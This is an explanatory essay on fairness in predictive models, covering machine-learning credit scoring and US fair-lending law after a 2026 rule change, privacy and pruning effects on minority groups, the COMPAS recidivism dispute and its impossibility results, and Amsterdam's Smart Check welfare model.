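### Who gains from a more flexible model

Replacing an older model with machine learning can change who gets credit and at what price. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted default on US mortgages with traditional and machine learning models. Machine learning lowered the predicted risk of some borrowers and raised that of others, and Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the change.

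This could have two causes. A flexible model can infer race from proxies and use it to predict default, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Or the model may fit the relationship between the permitted features and default more closely, which can affect groups differently if their features have different distributions.

The second effect can occur even if race has no bearing on default. Fuster and colleagues illustrate it in slides with a straight line and a curve. The following example uses invented numbers. Let x be an index of financial strength, and let the true probability of default, in percent, be x² − 4x + 9 for everyone. In group A, which makes up 80% of borrowers, half have x = −1 and half have x = 1. In group B, half have x = −2 and half have x = 2. The older model can fit only a straight line, and the best one is 10.6 − 4x. The new model can fit the curve exactly.

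| Borrower | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, x = −1 | 14.6% | 14% |
| Group A, x = 1 | 6.6% | 6% |
| Group B, x = −2 | 18.6% | 21% |
| Group B, x = 2 | 2.6% | 5% |

Everyone in group A gains and everyone in group B loses, even though the groups have the same average x and the new model does not infer anyone's group. Group B loses because its members' values of x are more spread out and the true curve lies above the line at both ends.

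To separate the two effects in real data, Fuster and colleagues fitted both kinds of model with and without race. Adding race to the traditional model did not produce most of the change that machine learning did, so they attributed most of that change to flexibility rather than triangulation. The size of each share depends on whether one adds race or flexibility first, but they report in a VoxEU column that the order did not alter their qualitative results. The finding is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's result that separate models for each group were hardly more accurate than a shared one.

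In a simulated credit market, machine learning increased differences in interest rates between and within groups, but the VoxEU column reports that it also helped disadvantaged groups get approved. Blattner and Nelson, however, cite the same research as a warning that machine learning can reduce approvals. If the new predictions are accurate, the higher rates come from a model that is "too good", in Barocas and Selbst's phrase, and banning inputs that reveal race would do little to reduce them.

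### Privacy and compression

Developers also choose training methods for reasons unrelated to credit or fairness, such as protecting people's data or saving memory. These choices can shift errors onto small groups while hardly affecting overall accuracy. The main experiments used images and text, so they show that this can happen but not how much it matters in lending.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any training result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Training a neural network normally involves calculating a gradient for each record, which is the adjustment to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce its error on that record. The usual way to train within the privacy limit is to shorten ("clip") any gradient longer than a fixed length, average the gradients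 in each batch, and add random noise.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested how differential privacy affects accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 images of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With it, the model recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. Accuracy on 8s fell this much even though the privacy guarantee was fairly loose, with an ε of 6.23, which lets one record change the probability of a result about 500-fold.

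Neither clipping nor noise alone caused this, as the model still recognised 93% of 8s with just one of them. Rare examples produce long gradients because the model has not yet learned them. Late in private training, the average gradient was about 110 units long for 8s and 11 for common digits, while the clipping limit was 1. Clipping therefore removed far more of what the model could have learned from an 8. A random batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, too few to outweigh the noise. Larger batches narrowed the gap but weakened the privacy guarantee.

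Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern when they trained a model to classify gender on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones. Training with differential privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker faces. But *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* reported in 2020 that on two datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy. Which group loses more may also depend on the type of model, the privacy method and how complex each group's data are, so a lender would have to test its own model.

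Compression makes a model smaller so that it runs on cheaper devices. One method, pruning, takes the weights (the numbers inside the network) that are closest to zero and sets them to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and pruned up to 99% of the weights. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table's figures after pruning are calculated from the relative changes reported in the paper.

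| | Men, before and after | Women, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people labelled blond (false positive rate) | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Blond people missed | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.91% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that after pruning, the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women. They suggest pruning preserves overall performance by doing worse on rare cases. However, the male rate started very low, so it rose by less than half a percentage point. The share of blond people the model missed rose more for women than for men, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The contrast by age was clearer, with total errors rising by 49% for older men and 8% for young men. Pruning spread the new errors unevenly, but which group it harmed most depends on the measure.

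Better technique can avoid some of this damage. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* reported in 2023 that networks could lose up to 90% of their weights without added bias if developers pruned the whole network together and trained it further afterwards, but that bias appeared at higher levels of pruning. A developer who accepts the first compressed model with good overall accuracy may therefore harm a small group in ways that more work would have prevented.

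### Many equally good models

Training rarely leads to a single best model. Changing the random starting point, the selection of records or the choice between two overlapping features can produce a model that is just as accurate but makes different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In the invented example below, a lender tests two models on 2,000 past borrowers, of whom 1,600 belong to group A and 400 to group B.

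| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused, group A | 60 of 1,200 (5%) | 90 of 1,200 (7.5%) |
| Good borrowers refused, group B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| Defaulters approved, group A | 60 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Defaulters approved, group B | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total errors | 200 (10%) | 200 (10%) |

If all loans are alike, the lender earns the same from either model. A developer who looks only at total errors might pick the first model by chance, and good borrowers in group B would then be twice as likely to be refused as under the second.

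In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before they use one for credit, housing or employment. In the last step of the traditional disparate impact test, a rejected applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Model multiplicity makes it likely that one exists, but the applicant usually has no access to the data or the model needed to find it. Researchers dispute how often making a model fairer reduces its accuracy, but this argument needs only cases in which the loss is zero or negligible.

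The argument depends on what counts as an alternative. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a strict definition: an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. Model 2 would fail this test because it makes 30 more errors in group A, but it could pass a test that considers only the lender's total errors and the difference between groups. Choosing between these definitions means deciding whether members of one group may be made worse off to reduce another group's disadvantage, which statistics cannot settle.

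Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that once it is known which past borrowers repaid, it is easy to construct a rule that classifies all of them correctly and has any desired effect on the groups. Such a rule may be useless for new applicants, so an alternative model must perform well on data that was not used to build it. They conclude that a purely quantitative definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will not work and that courts need a standard of reasonableness. They also show that finding the best alternative can be computationally hard, but they consider this a weak obstacle in practice because a company can look for an improvement without finding the best possible model.

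Small samples make any apparent improvement uncertain. In the example, Model 2's advantage in group B is based on 30 borrowers. The 2026 paper offers a formal test for whether an alternative exists, which starts from the assumption that none does. Such a test will often miss a real alternative when there are few records from a minority group, so thin data can also make it harder to prove that a lender should have chosen another model. Lenders also lack repayment records for the people they refused, which is the "selective labels" problem in the paper's title.

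### US credit law after the 2026 rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", which applied the disparate impact standard from employment law to credit. Under the last step of that standard, a lender using Model 1 might have faced a claim that Model 2 was a less discriminatory alternative.

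The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau argued that the text of the act does not provide for disparate impact claims. The regulation now prohibits neutral criteria only if they are proxies that someone designed or applied with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. Thin files and accidental differences between models do not meet that description. A lender that deliberately chose Model 2 to approve more people from group B might fear being accused of advantaging them, although the rule does not address that case directly.

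In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, disputes the bureau's reading. It points out that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court had approved disparate impact claims under similar language in employment law before Congress passed ECOA.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two fair lending consultancies sued in the District of Columbia on 27 May. They allege that the bureau exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the parties would not finish filing their arguments until 12 January 2027 and that the court had not scheduled a hearing. The National Urban League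 and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit on 29 October, with NCLC among their lawyers (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

NCLC notes that mortgage applicants can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court approved such claims in 2015. A private plaintiff could also ask a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation of ECOA. State law matters more for car loans, credit cards and student loans, and several states, including New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, have strong statutes.

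In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The settlement resolved the allegations without a trial and required Earnest to introduce a system for overseeing and testing its models. A college's default rate is the kind of coarse feature Barocas and Selbst warned about, because it lowers a reliable borrower's score when other students at the same college did not repay.

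## The COMPAS risk score and the conflict between fairness definitions

The best-known dispute about fairness in machine learning concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Journalists reported in 2016 that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as White defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Better records or a different model could narrow some of the gaps in health care and credit, but neither would fully close the gap in wrongful flags.

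### Two accurate descriptions of one score

Northpointe, now called equivant, based COMPAS on 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and criminal records supply the rest. According to ProPublica, the news organisation that investigated the score, the formula includes factors such as education and whether the defendant has a job, but Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret. Race is not an input. Defendants receive a score from 1 to 10 for each of several risks, including a new offence, a violent offence and failure to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

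ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the journalists obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, since the county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They searched public records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The journalists counted any new arrest within two years as recidivism, except for traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing.

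In their main comparison, the journalists counted medium and high scores as flags. The table gives their counts for Black and White defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who were not flagged. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, or one minus the false discovery rate.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
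| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it had failed to flag a far larger share of White defendants than of Black defendants.

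Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argues that these statistics ignore the difference in base rates and that the score was equally accurate for both groups. The last row of the table supports the claim about accuracy, because a flag was about as reliable for Black defendants as for White ones. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) examined the same data and found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race.

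As in the earlier loan example, Northpointe and ProPublica each had a fairness measure that supported their side. Northpointe's measure matters to a judge who doesn't yet know whether a defendant will reoffend, while ProPublica's matters to a defendant who would not have reoffended.

Northpointe's defence of the score does not hold for sex. Among people with high scores, an estimated 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men were arrested again within two years, so the same score overstated women's risk compared with men's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

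### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from the difference in base rates. For any one group, let *p* be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of *N* people, *pN* have a new arrest, and the score flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For each of these correct flags there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest gives:

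FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal. In the invented example below, both groups have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| People with a new arrest | 1,500 | 1,200 |
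| Of these, flagged (65%) | 975 | 780 |
| Flagged with no new arrest | 650 | 520 |
| People with no new arrest | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Group A has more correct flags, and therefore more false ones, but fewer people with no new arrest to share them.

Lowering group A's false positive rate to 29% while keeping its PPV at 60% would raise its false negative rate from 35% to 57%. Chouldechova calculated that closing the gap in false positive rates this way in the Broward data would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest. Using a higher cutoff for everyone doesn't remove the gap. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for White defendants.

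Another option is to give up equal PPV. If a better score brought group A's false positive rate down to 29% and left its false negative rate at 35%, 69% of the people it flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may sometimes be the best choice, and found that allowing even a small difference in PPV makes many more combinations of error rates possible. A court could also choose among these combinations by setting a different threshold for each race, but that would invite a claim of disparate treatment.

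### What the impossibility theorem rules out

COMPAS produces a range of scores, and the formula above covers only a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that serve as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% have the outcome.
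- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*:

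(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. The right-hand side is then the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when *y* is 1, where the division is undefined and *x* must be 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, so prediction is perfect.

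If base rates are equal, a score can meet the conditions but will not necessarily do so. Giving everybody the shared base rate as their score would meet them, but such a score would be useless to a judge. The theorem applies to any method of assigning probabilities, so replacing COMPAS with human estimates would not avoid it.

The theorem rules out exact equality on all three measures at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But they did not show that a gap of any particular size is inevitable, or that improving one measure must worsen another. If a more accurate score in the example raised PPV to 0.8 and lowered FNR to 0.2 for both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 20% for group A and 13% for group B. Every kind of error would be rarer, and the gap would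 shrink from 14 percentage points to 7, although group A's rate would still be one and a half times group B's.

COMPAS's accuracy left room for improvement. ProPublica found that it scored about 0.64 on a measure similar to the AUC, or 0.66 using the full scale from 1 to 10. In its validation study, Northpointe had described an AUC of 0.70 as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

### Which measure is a measure of fairness?

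The mathematics does not determine whether fairness requires equal predictive value or equal error rates. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends comparing error rates. She argues that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. Decisions involve weighing one kind of mistake against another. Criminal trials, for instance, let many guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one, and it would be unfair to strike that balance differently for different races.

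Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward County, COMPAS produced 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, and 0.76 among White defendants. She treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as proof.

Chouldechova's work shows how error rates can affect defendants. Suppose a court gives people flagged as high risk sentences 12 months longer than everyone else's. Among people who would not have been arrested again, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants is 12 months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants in this group would serve about 2.6 months more on average. However, some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and a false positive may then benefit the person flagged.

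Hellman's opponents can reply that a single threshold already gives everyone's interests the same weight. COMPAS flags a defendant with a score of 5 regardless of race. The ratios differ because more Black defendants have scores above the threshold, and equalising them would require flagging one defendant but not another with the same estimated risk.

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more general objection in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and sorts them into two rooms. For example, suppose room 1 has ten people whose coins have an 80% chance of heads and ten whose coins have a 20% chance, while in room 2 the chances are 60% and 40%. A predictor reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%.

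Each room has an expected ten heads and ten tails, so the base rates are equal. Of the ten people who get tails, the predictor wrongly predicts heads for an average of two in room 1 and four in room 2. The false positive rates are therefore 20% and 40%, even though the predictor used each person's exact chance of heads and ignored the rooms. The positive predictive values also differ, at 80% and 60%. Hedden concludes that none of the usual statistical criteria except calibration can be a requirement of fairness.

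The example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but Hellman does not claim that they do. The example also assumes that the labels are correct and that nobody was wronged in the distribution of coins. COMPAS estimates risk from criminal records and circumstances such as unemployment, which may reflect earlier unfair treatment.

Robert Long, also a philosopher, goes further in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) and argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. One problem is that a group's rate depends on who else is in the group. Suppose the Broward police had arrested another 1,638 Black residents who received low scores and had no later arrest. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 23%, matching the White rate, but COMPAS would still have wrongly flagged the same 805 people.

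Calibration has a similar weakness. A lender could give all residents of a neighbourhood the same score, based on the local default rate, and ignore their incomes. The score could be calibrated for every racial group while the lender refused reliable borrowers in poor areas. Northpointe's measure is therefore not a sufficient test of fairness, even for someone who rejects false positive rates as a measure.

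Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023) that decisions should be judged by their consequences, and that imposing a formal definition of fairness can harm the groups it was meant to protect. A court could equalise false positive rates by detaining more low-risk White defendants, which would help no Black defendant. It could also release more high-risk Black defendants, but their neighbours might suffer much of the resulting crime. Comparing consequences directly also lets a court consider options other than changing the risk threshold for detention, such as paying for defendants' transport to court.

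This approach still requires someone to decide how the harm of a week in jail compares with that of a burglary. A policy that minimises total harm may also concentrate wrongful detention on one group, unless the calculation accounts for how harm is distributed. Courts also cannot observe whether a released defendant commits a crime, which is the most important consequence.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

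All the figures above use a new arrest as a stand-in for a new crime. As with the health-care score that predicted cost, the recorded target differs from what the user wants to know. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people in the "no new arrest" rows must therefore have reoffended without being caught, and some of those arrested may have committed no crime.

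If the police catch offenders from one group more often, base rates of rearrest are a misleading measure of reoffending. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 400 of the reoffenders in one group and 250 in the other. The base rates of rearrest are 40% and 25%, although the groups reoffend equally often. A score calibrated to rearrest would show a difference in risk that does not exist, and the conflict between fairness measures would result from policing rather than behaviour. Police patrols can also change the arrest data from which a system learns.

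Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied its two-year cutoff only to people without a new arrest. Its dataset therefore contained too many recidivists, which inflated the base rates and positive predictive values. The false positive rate was unaffected because it is calculated only among people with no new arrest.

### Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

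Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that meeting common definitions of fairness would in theory reduce public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, arguing that COMPAS reflects racial bias in arrests and that models like it make the bias worse. They also argue that a fairer model that predicts rearrest less accurately may be no worse at predicting crime.

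They first estimated the effect of race on the scores in ProPublica's data. To do this, they compared Black defendants with other defendants who had similar recorded characteristics, either by matching individuals or by giving more weight to people from under-represented categories. The estimates ranged from 12% to 19%, which they interpret as how much being Black raises a person's score.

This interpretation holds only if the matched people do not differ in any other way that affects the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables, including sex, year of birth, marital status and custody status, has no measure of prior arrests or convictions. COMPAS does not receive race as an input, so any effect of race must pass through the information it does receive, and prior arrests are an obvious candidate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues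 had already noted that Black defendants were more likely to have prior arrests, which predict rearrest.

Chouldechova's analysis suggests that differences in age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge explain part of the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. After she adjusted for those factors, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. Her adjustment assumed that the effect of age is linear, and the remaining gap could change if it is not.

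Whether to adjust for prior arrests depends on what they represent. If they reflect how defendants behaved, an analysis that omits them wrongly attributes differences in behaviour to the score, but if they reflect heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods, adjusting for them hides part of the unfairness. Researchers cannot use statistical matching to determine which view is right.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also attribute 79% of the bias to the data and 21% to the model. They had neither the COMPAS formula nor the data Northpointe used to build it. In their analysis, the data are scores that COMPAS had already produced, and the model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, trained to reproduce those scores. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions. The regression therefore had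 a larger disparity than COMPAS, but this comparison does not measure how much bias COMPAS added beyond what was in its own training data.

The percentages are also hard to interpret. The 21% is the increase in their measure of disparity from its value for the original scores. The same increase is 17% of the final disparity.

A model that imitates COMPAS can widen the gap between groups because it outputs only yes or no. Suppose COMPAS gives high scores to 60% of young defendants and 30% of older ones, and the model uses only age. It makes the fewest mistakes by predicting a high score for every young defendant and for no older one. If 80% of one group and 40% of another are young, COMPAS gives high scores to 54% and 42% of them, but the model predicts high scores for 80% and 40%. The gap grows from 12 to 40 percentage points. A developer could avoid much of this by having the model report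 probabilities instead.

To test how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained models under two of them. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, and equalised odds requires equal false positive and false negative rates. They checked the predictions against ProPublica's follow-up records, corrected for the error that Barenstein found. The table shows the number of mistakes among 1,244 people, before and after each constraint. "Missed" people were recorded as reoffending, but the model did not flag them.

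| | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly flagged | 63 → 2 | 96 → 27 |
| Black people missed | 107 → 250 | 62 → 133 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 27 → 1 | 45 → 12 |
| Others missed | 124 → 171 | 89 → 128 |
| All errors | 321 → 424 | 292 → 300 |

The parity model is weak evidence that fairness can be achieved without a trade-off, because it equalized the groups by rating about 98% of each as low risk. Those ratings would protect people from wrongful detention but give a judge almost no information.

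The equalised odds result is more favourable to their argument, since total errors hardly changed. The false positive rate fell from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others, so the constraint narrowed the gap without removing it. But the constrained model wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and missed 110 more. Whether this is worse depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false positive. Someone who gives more weight to the liberty of people who pose no danger could reasonably prefer the constrained model.

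Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would answer that the follow-up records contain rearrests, so some apparent losses may result from correcting for biased policing. They cite strong evidence of such bias for some offences. For example, Black people made up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. However, their data do not measure undetected crime, so they cannot show that the constrained models predicted reoffending better. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little. It also has to change the scores of the right people, not just the group averages.

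Predicting only violent rearrests would avoid the problem of drug arrests, but violent rearrests are rarer and harder to predict. In ProPublica's sample, only 20% of the people whom COMPAS flagged for violence were later rearrested for a violent crime.

### From model properties to social values

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, questions whether a trade-off between model properties implies a conflict between social values. A fairness constraint limits which models a developer can choose, so the best remaining model cannot score higher than the best unconstrained model on the chosen measure of accuracy. It can score equally well if one of the most accurate models also meets the constraint. Any loss is on that measure, which may not correspond to anything people value.

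If rearrest is a worse indicator of crime for Black defendants than for White ones, a model can become less accurate at predicting rearrest but more accurate at predicting crime. When fairness and safety appear to conflict, Fazelpour would therefore examine the prediction target before asking anyone to choose between them. This supports the general reasoning of Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, but someone still has to show that the target is faulty in this way.

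Another reason is that judges, not models, make the final decision. A less accurate model may lead to better decisions if it helps where judges are weakest, or if judges know when to distrust it. Similarly, a model that treats groups equally may not lead to equal decisions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a study of Virginia by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave White defendants with the same risk score. Changing the score's error rates would not by itself remove that difference.

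The effects of a fairness rule can also change over time. Fazelpour gives the example of a lender that equalises approval rates by making loans that some disadvantaged borrowers cannot repay. The defaults damage their credit records, and the gap between groups may grow. A rule that looks fair in tests on old records can therefore make later outcomes less fair. Some rules with initial drawbacks can also bring benefits later.

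Fazelpour does not claim that value conflicts disappear. In Broward County, a judge with an imperfect score still has to risk either detaining someone harmless or releasing someone dangerous. If the groups' true rates of reoffending differ, no threshold will satisfy both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's. But it is an empirical question how much of the measured gap comes from that conflict and how much comes from arrest records or a mediocre score, and rearrest data alone are not enough to answer it.

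## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam's welfare department chose a measure of fairness before it used its risk score on real applicants, whereas US courts had used COMPAS for years before journalists and researchers began to argue about which measure it should meet. When early tests showed bias, the department corrected the model. It began a live pilot only after the corrected version had passed, but in the pilot the model was biased against different people than before.

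Amsterdam had reason to be careful. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that officials had used an algorithm to build risk profiles, and that the scandal brought down the government in 2021. In Rotterdam, officials used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how investigative journalists tested that model. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. When the journalists changed everyone's record to show poor Dutch language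 skills, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as when every record showed good skills. Women and parents also scored higher. The journalists had no data on who had broken the rules, so they could not compare error rates. Rotterdam suspended the model after its own tests revealed bias that it could not remove.

### What Smart Check was for

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. The city's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. An investigation can delay money the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told Guo and colleagues that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

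Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, with less bias and a larger share of them justified. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

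The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses an applicant had on file. Its designers left out sex, nationality, age and likely proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see what raised or lowered a score. The system flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee then checked whether the application merited investigation. If it did, a colleague investigated, and someone in another department made the final decision.

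The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which staff had labelled "investigation worthy" or not. The city admitted that staff could interpret this label subjectively. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to flag that group more often.

The people in these records were also unusual, because someone had already found a reason to investigate them. More than 50% of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the label applies to half of the training cases but only 7% of ordinary applicants. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. The odds for an average person are 1 in the training data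 and 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, among ordinary applicants, so the score has to be adjusted by the same factor:

1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%

About one in eleven applicants at the threshold would therefore merit investigation. The calculation assumes that the two populations differ only in how common the label is and that caseworkers flagged the right people. The true figure could be quite different, but a threshold that looks sensible on the training data can flag far too many people in practice.

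### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four rates for the first version of the model, for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The base rates follow from two of them. Dividing the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged by the false positive rate gives the share of the group that did not merit investigation:

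- Dutch: 13.70% / 25.86% = 53%, so the base rate is 47%.
- Non-Dutch: 17.68% / 43.88% = 40%, so the base rate is 60%.

The table shows what the rates imply for 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, investigation worthy | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, not investigation worthy | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, investigation worthy | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, not investigation worthy | 393 | 226 |
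| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of the four measures. It flagged them more often, wrongly flagged a larger share of the group, and was much more likely to flag those who had done nothing to merit it. On the fourth measure, the false discovery rate, it appears biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. The difference in base rates helps explain how both descriptions can be accurate, as they were for COMPAS.

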